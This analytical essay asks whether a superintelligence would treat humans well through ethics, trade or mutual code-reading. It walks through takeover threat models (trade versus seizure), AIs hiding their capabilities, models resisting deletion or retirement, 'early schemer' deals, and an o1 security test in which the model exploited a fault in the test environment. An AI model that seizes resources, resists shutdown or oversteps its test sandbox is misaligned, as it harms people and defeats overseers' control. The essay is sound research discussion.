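The philosopher Steve Petersen argues in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016) that a superintelligence could reason its way to ethics even if somebody built it to make paperclips. His argument relies mainly on premises he thinks Bostrom accepts, and it doesn't depend on anyone being able to punish the machine.

1. **Even simple-sounding goals are vague.** A machine that maximizes paperclips has to know whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips in a computer simulation. It also matters whether an object still counts as a paperclip when nobody is left to clip any paper. Programmers can't settle all such questions in advance, so the machine will have to learn what its goal is.
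2. **It learns by looking for coherence.** It tries to fit its possible goals, its plans and its beliefs about the world into a consistent whole.
3. **Coherence extends over time.** A mind can't carry out long plans if it expects its later self to undo them. Petersen borrows a character of Street's called Hortense, a version of the man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save on the anaesthetic. She knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she considers hiring thugs to drag herself there.
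4. **For software, a later self is not very different from a descendant.** A program can be copied, split or rewritten. What connects its earlier and later versions is a continuing purpose.
5. **The connection also runs backwards.** The machine's purpose came from its designers, so to learn its own goal it has to consider what they wanted. They presumably wanted paperclips that people could use.
6. **It does not end with the designers.** Their goals are bound up with those of other people. The machine ends up looking for the most coherent way to satisfy everyone's goals, and Petersen thinks this plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

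Petersen's second step answers an old puzzle he calls Hume's dilemma. If a mind changes its final goal for a reason, the reason must come from some deeper standard, and that standard was its real final goal all along. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the mind hasn't learned anything. Petersen replies that coherence can guide the change without being a goal itself. When Scrooge comes to prefer good cheer to money, we could say either that he always wanted happiness and has found a better way to get it, or that he has new values. Petersen doesn't think there is a sharp line between the two.

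Petersen gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical. If his argument had six independent and equally likely steps, each would need to be about 82% likely to give that figure. He concedes that the argument fails for a machine whose goal is simple enough to specify completely, such as making as many objects as possible of a particular alloy, shape and size.

The fifth step seems the least secure. People often understand exactly what their parents wanted for them and choose something else without being incoherent. Many people who know that natural selection shaped them to reproduce still use contraception. A machine could likewise learn that its designers wanted useful paperclips and regard this only as a fact about its designers. It would treat the fact as guidance only if the standard by which it learned its goals required this. Petersen admits that it is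 a mystery how anyone would specify such a standard in detail. If people have to specify the standard correctly, a superintelligence would not become ethical automatically.

Coherence alone certainly isn't enough. Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants to maximize suffering.

### Recognizing a reason and acting on it

All these arguments face the objection that a mind could see a good reason to help people and still not want to. Bostrom used this Humean view to support the independence of intelligence and goals. A superintelligence might agree with every line of de Lazari-Radek and Singer's paper and still have no desire to act on it.

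The best reply compares altruism with prudence. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel considered someone who will need to speak Italian in Rome in a few weeks. That person has a reason to start learning it now, even if they have no desire to. People do act on such reasons, so it seems that recognizing a reason can move them without a desire they already have. Nagel argued that altruism works similarly. If my future need gives me a reason to act now, although I don't feel it now, then another person's need can also give me a reason, although I never feel it. If I deny this, I forget that I am only one person among others who are equally real.

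A superintelligence would have to be good at prudence, so on this view it would already have most of what altruism requires. Sidgwick had noted that prudence and altruism differ because the distinction between individuals seems real and fundamental. If I make a sacrifice for my future self, I benefit later. Petersen answers that this distinction would mean much less to software. A mind that runs as a thousand copies might find it hard to say which copies' interests count as its own.

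A superintelligence's copies would all have the same goals. Yudkowsky argued in 1999 that an agent seeking power as a means to a goal has no reason to insist on having the power itself, and should be equally willing to let anyone else with the same goal have it. A paperclip maximizer could be completely impartial in this sense, sacrificing itself for any other paperclip maximizer, and still care nothing for people.

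Humeans can also explain the student of Italian by saying that most people have a standing desire for their lives to go well, even when they don't feel it. Philosophers have not settled this dispute, but a prediction about superintelligence may not depend on it. Even if Nagel is right about creatures who respond to reasons as humans do, a machine that ignored those reasons could still be powerful, as Bostrom argued with Parfit's example of the man and his Tuesdays. Nagel's argument therefore gives some hope only for machines that reason about what to value in roughly the way people do.

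### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky was once more confident than any of these philosophers that reason would be enough. In August 1999 he called the goals that programmers give an AI "unnecessary and unstable", and he expected a sufficiently intelligent mind to find out what was right and do it.

He gave up this view over several years and described the process in a series of posts in September 2008. At first he changed his plans without admitting that he had been wrong. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he wrote about his 2001 self, from the year of *Creating Friendly AI*, as if he were another person, fighting "a rearguard action against the truth". This earlier self kept raising his estimate of the probability that he was mistaken, and kept finding new justifications for the same plan.

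The turning point came when Yudkowsky understood the idea of an optimization process, which is any process that steers the world towards a narrow range of outcomes that would be very unlikely to come about by chance. Natural selection does this when it produces eyes and wings, though it has no mind or moral aims. Yudkowsky had been picturing a superintelligence as a kind of wise person. Once he thought of it as a very powerful optimization process, he could ask which outcomes it would steer towards, and he couldn't infer them from its power alone.

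A superintelligence might work out which action would do the most good and then perform it. Adding one instruction that reverses the ranking would make it perform the action that would do the most harm. The altered machine would know everything the original knows about right and wrong, and it would plan just as well. If both machines are possible, then knowing what is right can't by itself make a mind do it.

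He called the post of 30 September *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. In another post in the series, *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he identified the mistake in his old argument. He had assumed, without noticing, that if something is right, some argument for it must be able to persuade any mind. Without that assumption, he could keep believing that some things really are right and still expect a superintelligence to ignore them.

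Yudkowsky had also changed his mind about whether goals last. In 1999 he thought initial goals were unstable, but in 2010 he and his colleagues used the example of Gandhi's pill to argue that most goals would be stable. They wrote that the challenge was to select an AI "that prefers to be Friendly" from an enormous range of possible minds. This was much the same as the advice from Bostrom that Yudkowsky had rejected in December 1998.

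## Whether cooperation pays an agent far stronger than its partners

Even if reasoning doesn't lead a superintelligence to care about people, it might still treat them well because it gets something in return. Even very powerful minds would gain from exchange, according to More, while den Otter thought that a self-sufficient mind would have nothing to buy. Economics gives good support to More's view on the narrow question of whether the stronger party can gain anything from trade. It is much harder to show that the stronger party would gain more by trading than by taking what the weaker party has.

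### Why the stronger party can gain from trade

Members of the Extropians' list were still arguing about this in the autumn of 2000. Jeff Davis (2000), in *Why would AI want to be friendly?*, wrote that he had never understood the idea that a superintelligence would squash people like bugs. He argued that cooperation is unavoidable because nothing exists in isolation, so everything has to adapt to what is around it. He also thought that more intelligent beings are more aware of the value of cooperation. But he counted competition as a form of cooperation, and his example was a lion that keeps a herd of wildebeest strong by killing the weak and the unlucky, which may benefit the herd but doesn't benefit the animals killed.

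*Rational Universal Benevolence* (2011), by the AI researcher Mark Waser, based its case for benevolent machines on game theory and the evolution of ethics. J. Storrs Hall, in *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter from his book on AI, also used the law of comparative advantage, under which two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at making everything.

In Hall's example, you can make either eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, while your neighbour Joe can make only one of either in that time.

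| | Widgets per hour | Doohickeys per hour | Widgets given up to make one doohickey |
|---|---|---|---|
| You | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Joe | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose you make both widgets and doohickeys faster than Joe does, but a doohickey takes you as long as two widgets and takes Joe only as long as one. In an eight-hour day, you make 64 widgets and Joe makes eight doohickeys, and you then give him 12 widgets for his doohickeys. You end up with 52 widgets and eight doohickeys, which would have taken you eight and a half hours to make by yourself. Joe ends up with 12 widgets, which would have taken him 12 hours. The trade saves you half an hour and saves him four. Hall concluded that AIs would still find it worthwhile to trade with humans after becoming much more productive than them.

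Both sides gain at any price between one and two widgets per doohickey, but the law doesn't determine the price within that range. If Joe needs the deal much more than you do, you may be able to pay him barely more than one widget per doohickey, and he will gain almost nothing.

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein apply the same reasoning to machines in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. It is better than people at everything, including looking after its own computers, but the effort it spends on maintenance can't go to finding primes. It might therefore do better to have a human look after the servers in exchange for something it can produce easily, such as the formula for a vaccine. The AI could copy itself and do both jobs, as they acknowledge, but the copies would need computing power too, and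 as long as that was scarce, the AI would still have to choose which job to use it for.

### Long lives, reputations and the cost of fighting

Cheating a partner often benefits an agent in the short run. Hall thought AIs would take a longer view than people do, because people die and AIs need not. An AI might expect to live in the world its actions helped to create, and could not count on dying before anyone found out what it had done. This agrees with Axelrod and Hamilton's condition for direct reciprocity, which is easier to meet when partners expect many more encounters.

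Hall also regarded trustworthiness as an asset. An agent that can guarantee it will keep its word can make beneficial deals that nobody would offer to a known cheat. He expected self-improving AIs to keep this ability for the same reason they would keep their knowledge of economics.

Violence also destroys much of what the winner hoped to gain. Hall cites a 2006 World Bank survey of wealth per person. In rich countries, it estimated that only about 2% was natural resources such as farmland, and about 17% was produced capital such as factories and roads. The remaining 80% was intangible, mainly people's education and skills and the value of their institutions. A conqueror who killed the inhabitants would lose most of this wealth. But skills and institutions are valuable mainly to those who can hire the people or live under the laws. A superintelligence with better skills of its own might not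 need them, and might get far more out of the land than its owners had.

Omohundro (2009), in *Creating a Cooperative Future*, suggested that weaker agents could deter attacks by making them use up too many resources. This could work because setting a problem is often much easier than solving it. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large prime numbers, but recovering them from the product can be extremely hard. Omohundro thought that agents in conflict would make their structure so complicated that rivals had to waste resources on understanding it. Since this would drain all sides, they would have a reason to agree on peace, and some weaker agents might be able to coexist with stronger ones. This protection works best when the attacker wants information. It works less well when the attacker wants only physical materials, just as a lock doesn't stop someone from melting down a safe for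 its steel.

Salib and Goldstein argue that because fighting destroys resources, both sides can gain from a bargain. Suppose a war between humans and AIs would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each would then get 40% on average, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than 40%.

Very unequal sides can still strike a bargain, but the weaker side gets much less. If the AI were 99% sure of winning a war that would destroy only 1% of resources, it could expect about 98% of the resources from fighting, and humans could expect about 1%. Both would gain from a deal that gave humans between 1% and 2%. As the AI became surer of winning with little destruction, the share that humans could hold out for would shrink towards nothing.

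Salib and Goldstein also point to evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less conflict between them today. In a randomized trial, Israelis who received the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace. But these findings come from groups of humans who could seriously harm each other.

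### Trade or seizure

In a simple model, the stronger party can either trade with the weaker party or eliminate it and seize its resources. Trade brings the stronger party a gain of g in every period. Seizing the resources brings it r in every period, after a one-off loss of F from the fight. The discount factor, d, is the value it places on a gain in the next period relative to the same gain now. If d is 0.9, the later gain is worth 90% as much.

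Trading for ever is worth g/(1 − d), and seizing is worth r/(1 − d) − F. Multiplying both by 1 − d shows that trade wins only if

g + (1 − d)F > r.

In an invented example, an agent gains 1 per period from trade or 5 from seizure, but loses 100 in the fight.

| Discount factor, d | Value of trading | Value of seizing | g + (1 − d)F, compared with r = 5 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | −50 | 11 | Trade |
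| 0.96 | 25 | 25 | 5 | Equal |
| 0.99 | 100 | 400 | 2 | Seizure |

An impatient agent trades because a war would bring losses immediately and most of its benefits later. A patient agent is more willing to accept those losses for the sake of the later benefits.

This reverses the usual lesson about repeated games. Patience supports cooperation in Axelrod and Hamilton's model because a cheated partner is still around and stops helping. But a partner who no longer exists can't retaliate, and the most the stronger party loses by eliminating it is g. Hall's argument about long lives therefore works only if the weaker party, or somebody who sympathizes with it, survives to respond. Reputation also stops mattering to an agent that has eliminated everyone who might have traded with it, though it may still matter if other powerful agents are watching.

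Comparative advantage guarantees that g, the gain from trade, is positive as long as the two parties' opportunity costs differ and trading itself uses few enough resources. It doesn't guarantee that g is greater than r, the agent's return on what it seizes. More power also tends to make seizure more attractive, because a stronger agent needs fewer resources to win, which lowers F, and can do more with what it seizes, which raises r.

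People sometimes seize wealth even when trade would make their society richer. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which focused on wealthy Jewish merchants and took all its victims' assets. Portugal lost much of its commercial class, and foreign merchants became reluctant to do business there because they couldn't recover debts from people in prison. But the Inquisition didn't bear most of these losses, and it used the assets to find more victims.

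### The cost of keeping the weaker party alive

Yudkowsky argued against relying on trade in a 2024 essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He was answering people who thought machines would leave the Earth alone because the rest of the solar system is so large. A superintelligence might surround the Sun with a Dyson shell, a structure that captures all its light. Leaving a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth would reduce its energy supply by only about 0.000000045%. He compared this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had about $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but that doesn't mean he would send the money.

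Humans might offer to trade for the sunlight. Yudkowsky compared this to getting $77 from Arnault by selling him a biscuit. Arnault wouldn't pay $77 even if he valued the biscuit at more than that, because he could buy one for much less elsewhere. Similarly, humans would have to use their sunlight to produce something that a superintelligence valued more than anything it could make with the same sunlight. Yudkowsky thought it would be rather odd if they could.

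He explained comparative advantage with two countries that make hot dogs and buns. Trading saves the more productive country one hour of work in 26, and the other five in 50. He didn't dispute that both gain, but he objected that the calculation takes both countries' existence for granted. It leaves out the resources the weaker party needs to live, and whether the stronger party could use them better.

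Yudkowsky uses horses as an example of what can happen when this assumption fails. The economic historian Gregory Clark, in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), reports that Britain still employed 3.25 million horses in 1901, long after the Industrial Revolution began, but fewer than two million by 1924. Clark observes that the horses could always have kept their jobs at some wage, but that wage was too low to pay for their feed. Yudkowsky's other example is the European conquest of the Americas, where the land was often worth more to the newcomers than trade with the people living on it.

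The same thing could happen to Joe. He can make eight doohickeys a day, and you would have to give up 16 widgets to make them yourself. Joe won't accept less than eight widgets for them, so you can gain at most eight widgets a day by trading with him. If the field that feeds him could power a machine that makes nine widgets a day, you would do better to take the field, unless you lost too much in taking it.

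Suppose you then become a thousand times better at making both products. Joe is still worth at most eight widgets a day to you, but you can now make that many in less than four seconds. You can probably also make far better use of his field.

Salib and Goldstein argue that trade with humans could become more valuable as an AI becomes more powerful, because the AI's time becomes too valuable to use on lesser tasks. This can happen if the AI improves much more at some tasks than at others. If you could make 80 widgets an hour but still only four doohickeys, you would give up 20 widgets for each doohickey you made. Buying eight doohickeys a day from someone else for a total of 12 widgets would therefore leave you 148 widgets better off. Human labour thus stays valuable if AIs remain relatively bad at something they need. It is less likely to stay valuable to a superintelligence, which would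 have few such weaknesses and could design machines for physical work.

Salib and Goldstein also acknowledge that trade may break down if the AI is short of something humans need to survive, such as energy. They hope that a more powerful AI would overcome such shortages, such as by developing fusion power. But an agent that always has a use for more energy would still be short of it.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, repeated the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that a superintelligence would not keep humans as workers, trading partners or pets, because in each case something else would serve its purposes better. They also share den Otter's worry that people who had built one superintelligence could build a rival to it. In the model, this danger increases the benefit of seizure, because eliminating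 humans would also remove a threat.

### Hume and Gauthier on unequal parties

David Hume considered this problem in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined a species of rational creatures living among humans, so much weaker than us in body and mind that they could never make us feel their resentment. He thought that we ought to treat them gently out of humanity, but that we would not owe them justice and they could have no property, because rules of justice exist for the benefit of parties who need something from each other. He thought the relationship could not be called a society, since one side would command and the other obey.

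Humans living alongside a superintelligence would be in the same position as Hume's creatures. His distinction between justice and humanity is close to the one between cooperation and altruism. If he is right, weak creatures can't rely on justice to protect them and have to hope that the strong care about them.

Hume gave a real example that should make people cautious about such judgements. He wrote that Europeans were so superior to the native peoples of America that they were tempted to imagine themselves in this position, and threw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. A stronger party may therefore act on the mistaken belief that its partners have nothing to offer.

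The philosopher David Gauthier developed a modern theory of this kind in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He argued that morality consists of the constraints that rational, self-interested people would agree to because everyone does better when everyone keeps to them. This gives selfish people a reason to be moral, but only towards those they have something to gain from. Gauthier wrote that cooperation can benefit everyone only if their abilities are roughly equal or complement each other. Humans benefit from horses, for example, without cooperating with them. If one party does best by coercing the other, his theory gives it no reason to stop.

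Critics regard this as a serious defect in the theory, because it leaves animals and many severely disabled people outside morality. The defect matters less for predicting what a selfish superintelligence would do. Even under a theory designed to derive moral behaviour from self-interest, a selfish agent has no reason to treat partners morally if they are weak enough and have nothing to offer.

Hibbard (2005), in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, attributed the long trend towards human equality, including the end of slavery in most places and the spread of democracy, partly to people's social feelings and partly to their roughly equal intelligence. A chess champion's lead over other people is tiny compared with the lead a machine could have. Hibbard noted that a person can know only about 200 others well, but a sufficiently intelligent machine could know everyone and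 would therefore have enormous power to predict and manipulate them. Since machines would end the rough equality in intelligence, he wanted governments to regulate the machines' motives so that they would value the long-term well-being of all humans.

### When the stronger party might lose

A superintelligence might not be certain of victory, at least at first. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that the drives Omohundro described are less threatening in AIs that might defeat humanity but can't be confident of it. Such an AI is less likely to succeed if it attacks, and it has less reason to try, because it has to compare what it can expect from cooperating with what it would get from winning and from losing.

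For instance, suppose winning is worth 1 to the AI and losing is worth 0. If cooperation is worth 0.01, the AI should attack whenever its chance of winning is above 1%. If cooperation is worth 0.9, it should attack only when that chance is above 90%. Shulman therefore suggested that if people can't make AIs reliably safe, they could build ones whose wants take few resources to satisfy. People could also make believable commitments that narrow the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it would get by winning.

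In a 2024 essay, Yudkowsky gave several reasons to doubt that AIs will be satisfied with little. One is the commercial incentive of their makers, who would regard an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody as a failure, and would build another. He also argued that training an AI to solve hard problems teaches it to be tenacious. During a security test of OpenAI's o1 model, the program it was supposed to break into failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model found another fault that let it control the programs on the test machine, and used this to start the broken program and read the secret it had been told to find.

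This example shows that a model can pursue a task it is given very persistently. It doesn't show that the model wanted unlimited resources, since it could have finished the task and stopped. Yudkowsky's more technical argument is that modest wants may not last. An AI satisfied with a good enough result has no objection to building a more ambitious AI to get that result, and doing so might even take the least effort. He also expected that an AI trained by current methods would have many goals. If a little more energy would always help with even one of them, the AI would have a use for all the sunlight.

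### If AIs become powerful gradually

Den Otter's scenario required a very fast takeover. Hall thought this unlikely. He expected about ten years between the first AIs that could improve themselves and AIs significantly more capable than humans, and he thought no single person or group would control what happened in that time. Some of his reasoning now looks wrong, since he expected the first human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. But his conclusion may still be right, and More had expected something similar.

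A gradual rise would give people time to notice problems and correct them, but by itself it would not change what a selfish AI eventually did. Suppose the AI in the earlier example has a discount factor of 0.99 and that a war would cost it 1,000 at first. The left side of the inequality is then 11, which is more than 5, so the AI trades. If the cost later falls to 100, the left side falls to 2 and the AI seizes. Many years of profitable trade would therefore not show that the AI meant to keep trading.

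Hall recognized that large differences in power could undermine his argument. He wrote that AIs might differ in ability much more than humans do, and that an early lead might help some of them acquire resources. This could remove the evolutionary pressure towards reciprocal altruism.

A gradual shift in power can also cause a war by itself. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell explained that a declining state may attack while it still can, because a rising state can't credibly promise not to use its strength later. Humans who expected AIs to overtake them would have the same reason to strike early. AIs that understood this would have a reason to hide their capabilities, but doing so could also lead to war. Salib and Goldstein cite the historian Geoffrey Blainey's view that wars usually begin when nations disagree about their relative strength.

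### Legal rights and deals

Salib and Goldstein want to use the law to make peace more profitable. AI systems are currently property, so their owners may delete or retrain them whenever they like. An AI with goals of its own can therefore expect its owner to put an end to them, and further threats of punishment would make little difference. They represent this with a game in which humans and AIs can each attack or ignore the other:

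- If both ignore each other, each gets 3,000.
- If one attacks and the other doesn't, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim nothing.
- If both attack, each gets 1,000.

This is another prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack. An attack on AIs here means anything that stops them from pursuing their goals, including shutdown and retraining.

Nobody could enforce a contract not to attack, because the winner of the war would also control the courts. Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AIs the right to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. An AI could then develop a vaccine in exchange for computing power to use as it wished. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 deals each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have got from a successful attack.

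They consider contracts better than simply giving AIs a right not to be shut down. Such a right would benefit AIs at the expense of humans, so AIs might doubt that people would continue to respect it. Contracts benefit both sides, so both have a reason to keep the system going.

The calculation depends on how both sides value the future. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and write that it would generally just mean more deals were needed. But if each deal is worth 1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 300. To reach 5,000, the discount per deal has to be below 0.06%, which is quite possible if deals are frequent. With a discount of 5% a year, roughly 80 deals a year would be enough.

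What the attacker can do with the resources it seizes matters more. In Salib and Goldstein's model, an attack yields a single payoff while trade yields returns for ever, so a patient agent does better by trading. The trade-or-seizure example reaches the opposite result because the stolen resources also keep producing returns. Suppose that traders in Salib and Goldstein's game keep the 3,000 they get from peace. A successful attack then leaves the attacker with an extra 2,000, while 80 deals a year bring a trader 240. If the extra 2,000 earns more than 12% a year, seizure is better however patient the attacker is. A superintelligence that could put resources to very productive use would probably earn more than this. But if humans and AIs made billions of valuable deals, as Salib and Goldstein hope, trade could be far better.

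Even when trade is better for both sides, each has to trust the other. If one side attacks while the other is trading, the trader gets nothing. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 in total, an AI should choose it only when it thinks humans are at least 50% likely to do the same. If trade is worth 10,000, a one-in-six chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein think that granting rights would help here too, because it would show AIs that people intended to trade.

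The rights would also help AIs become rich, and they could spend the money on weapons or on making themselves more intelligent. Salib and Goldstein propose that AIs should lose their rights if they use their resources to increase their ability to harm humans. This condition is sensible, but it requires people to notice what an AI is doing and to be strong enough to enforce the penalty.

They concede that none of this would work on an arbitrarily powerful AI, which would lose almost nothing by attacking and would have no need to trade. Their proposal is mainly for AIs of roughly human ability, which could win or lose a war. They expect this stage to last longer than many people think, because an AI would have to be extremely powerful before it could ignore both what it would lose by fighting and what it would gain by trading. This is a reasonable case for giving AIs legal rights at that stage,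 but it would have done little to help den Otter's opponents, who were arguing about what happens afterwards.

*Making deals with early schemers* (2025), by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris, proposes more limited deals with AIs that secretly have different goals from their developers but are too weak to take over. Such an AI could admit this, or help with safety research, in return for resources later. It might accept because it has little chance of succeeding alone, and because its developers will probably soon replace it with another model that doesn't share its goals. These deals are difficult because the AI needs to believe that people will provide the resources, and people need to be able to tell whether it has done what it promised.

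Companies can also make some concessions cheaply. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This gives a model that objects to permanent deletion less to gain by resisting retirement. The promise does less to discourage resistance from a model that wants to achieve something in the world, because a stored model can't act.

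Deals like these could be very useful if they help people learn how to build AIs that care about humans. But an AI that has kept its promises only because it needed people will have no reason to keep them once it no longer needs people, unless keeping promises has become one of its final goals.

### The possibility of a stronger observer

A superintelligence might behave well because it isn't sure that it is the strongest agent. It might fear the distant civilizations that McCluskey warned of, and it might also worry that it is living in a simulation and that somebody is testing how it treats weaker creatures.

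How much this helps depends on what the AI would give up by being good. In the invented example with a discount factor of 0.99, trade becomes the better choice only if the AI thinks it at least 60% likely that an observer would take away everything it gained by seizure. But the AI would give up only about one part in two billion of its energy by letting sunlight reach the Earth. If it thought killing humans carried even a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything, and sparing them carried no such risk, it should spare them.

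But an AI can imagine other observers, such as one that would punish it for wasting energy on humans or one that would reward it for making as many paperclips as possible. These possibilities would cancel out unless the AI had reason to think some were more likely than others. It could have such a reason if evolution tends to produce cooperative civilizations, since these would be more likely to punish cruelty than kindness. This is very speculative, and an AI with better evidence about the universe might conclude that nobody was watching.

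In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares allowed that an AI might record people's brains before killing them, in case it later met aliens willing to pay for the recordings. He didn't find this possibility reassuring.

### If the strong care slightly

All these arguments treat the superintelligence as completely selfish, or at least completely indifferent to people. Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, argued in response to Soares in 2023 that the result could be very different if the superintelligence cared about people even slightly. It would have so many resources that keeping humans alive would take only a tiny fraction of them. Humans have many conflicting values and often show some concern for creatures that are no use to them. An AI produced by a messy training process might also have some concern for the people who already existed.

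In the model, this concern adds to the value of leaving people alone. If leaving them alone takes one part in two billion of the AI's energy, the concern needs to add only slightly more than the value of that energy. Keeping people alive could take even less. Yudkowsky calculated that eight billion human bodies use about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on the Earth, though growing food for them would take more.

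Christiano's argument is a serious one, and it affected his forecasts. In April 2023 he gave a 22% probability to an AI takeover, but only 11% to most humans dying because of one.

Yudkowsky agrees that sparing people would take few of a superintelligence's resources, and that it would spare them if it wanted to, but he doubts that it would want to. Arnault could give away $77 only about two billion times before he ran out of money, and he could spend $77 on far more than two billion things. Similarly, an AI with a few random, slight concerns would be unlikely to include humans among them. But an AI will have learned a great deal about the people who build and train it, and spent much of its existence responding to them. It is therefore more likely to care about humans than about any other particular thing in the universe, though even that may not be probable.

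Soares's main answer to Christiano was that an AI could care about people in many different ways, and that humans want a very specific one, in which the AI respects the wishes of the people who actually exist. An AI could have a slight interest in something similar and satisfy it in a way that people would hate. Dog breeders are often very fond of dogs, for example, but they have bred pugs that can hardly breathe. A superintelligence with a slight fondness for humans might replace us with creatures that are easier to please.

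Slight concern also won't protect people if sparing them takes a bigger sacrifice than the superintelligence is willing to make. Many people care somewhat about farm animals, but Salib and Goldstein note that consumers are often willing to pay little to prevent their suffering, and factory farming continues. Decent treatment would add noticeably to the price of meat, whereas a secure superintelligence could keep humans alive with a tiny share of its resources. During a takeover, however, people might still be able to fight back or build a rival, so sparing them could mean risking far more than a little sunlight. Concern that would protect people once the superintelligence was secure might be too weak to protect them before that.

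## Whether artificial minds would cooperate with one another, and with people

A superintelligence may gain little from cooperating with people, but it could gain a great deal from cooperating with another superintelligence. Den Otter, however, thought a peer would be worthless at best, and a liability if it might attack or compete for resources. Part of this danger comes from mistrust, since two minds that would both gain from peace may still fight if neither can tell what the other will do. Humans partly solve this problem with feelings such as gratitude and guilt, which make their promises more believable. Software might not need these feelings, because one program can read another's code.

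### Programs that read each other

In the donation game, each player can give up 1 point to give the other 3. Two selfish strangers who play it once both give nothing and get 0, although each would have got 2 if both had given.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studied games in which the players write programs to act for them, and each program can read the other's text before it acts. He took the idea from John von Neumann, who explained in the 1940s that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read.

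Suppose both players submit a program that helps if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise refuses. The texts match, so both programs help and each player gets 2. A player who submits anything else gets no help, and so gets 0 at most. Neither player can gain by being the only one to change programs, and Tennenholtz calls such a pair a program equilibrium. The players cooperate even though they don't expect to meet again, have no reputation to protect and don't care about each other.

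He also proved, more generally, that in any game programs of this kind can sustain every outcome that gives each player at least as much as that player could get if the others tried to punish them. Such an outcome needn't be fair. In the donation game the minimum is 0, so one program could always help while the other helped only 40% of the time. The first player would get 0.2 and the second 2.6, and neither could do better by changing only its own program. Reading each other's code can therefore remove the fear of being cheated, but the parties still have to bargain over who gets what, and a much stronger party can hold out for nearly everything.

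Requiring an exact match between programs' code is also a fragile basis for cooperation. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy of the program would stop the two copies from cooperating, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Superintelligences from different companies would hardly have identical code, so they couldn't rely on this method.

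A program could instead simulate the other program. But if the other program does the same, each simulation contains another simulation, and neither program ever decides. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that avoids this by helping without checking in a small fraction of cases and otherwise copying what the simulated program does. If the fraction is 1%, a chain of simulations will stop after about 100 programs on average, and all of them will help. This program loses only 0.01 on average against one that never helps.

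### Cooperation by proof

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used mathematical proof instead. Their program FairBot reads the other program, helps if it finds a proof that the other program will help it, and otherwise refuses. As long as FairBot's system of logic proves only true statements, nobody can exploit it.

When two FairBots meet, they both help, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed. This is less obvious, because each will help only if it can prove that the other will, so it seems equally consistent for both to refuse. They help because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, which applies to formal systems powerful enough to reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself.

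Take the statement "both FairBots help":

1. Suppose that this statement has a proof.
2. Each FairBot can then prove that the other will help, so its code makes it help. The statement is therefore true.
3. Anyone who reads the two programs can follow this reasoning without knowing whether a proof exists. The system can therefore prove that if the statement has a proof, it is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove the statement.
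5. Each FairBot finds a proof, provided it can search for long enough, and helps.

The fourth step relies on a self-referential sentence. Call the statement S, and let L be a sentence equivalent to "if L has a proof, then S is true". If L had a proof, the system could check that proof, apply L to it and so prove S. By the third step, S would then be true. So if L has a proof, S is true. This conclusion is equivalent to L, so the system has now proved L, and S follows.

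Two FairBots written in different programming languages can still cooperate, which makes them much more useful than programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves.

What a program does when it finds no proof matters a great deal. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, compared a bounded version of FairBot, which searches only for proofs up to a certain length, with a more trusting program that helps unless it can prove that the other will refuse. Their payoffs are the same as in the donation game, and these results hold when the programs can search for long enough:

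| Payoff to the program on the left | Always helps | Never helps | FairBot | Trusting program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always helps | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Never helps | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FairBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Trusting program | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Two trusting programs refuse to help each other. Each searches for a proof that the other will refuse, and Löb's theorem provides one, just as it provides two FairBots with proofs that the other will help. FairBot also exploits the trusting program. Duclaux and colleagues proved this by noticing that swapping "help" and "refuse" throughout either program turns it into the other. When the two meet, one must therefore help while the other refuses, and FairBot can't be the one that helps.

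Barasz and colleagues were dissatisfied that FairBot helps even programs that would help it regardless of what it did, so they designed PrudentBot. PrudentBot helps another program only if it can prove that the program will help it and would refuse to help a program that never helps. It cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but refuses to help a program that always helps, and so scores 3 against it.

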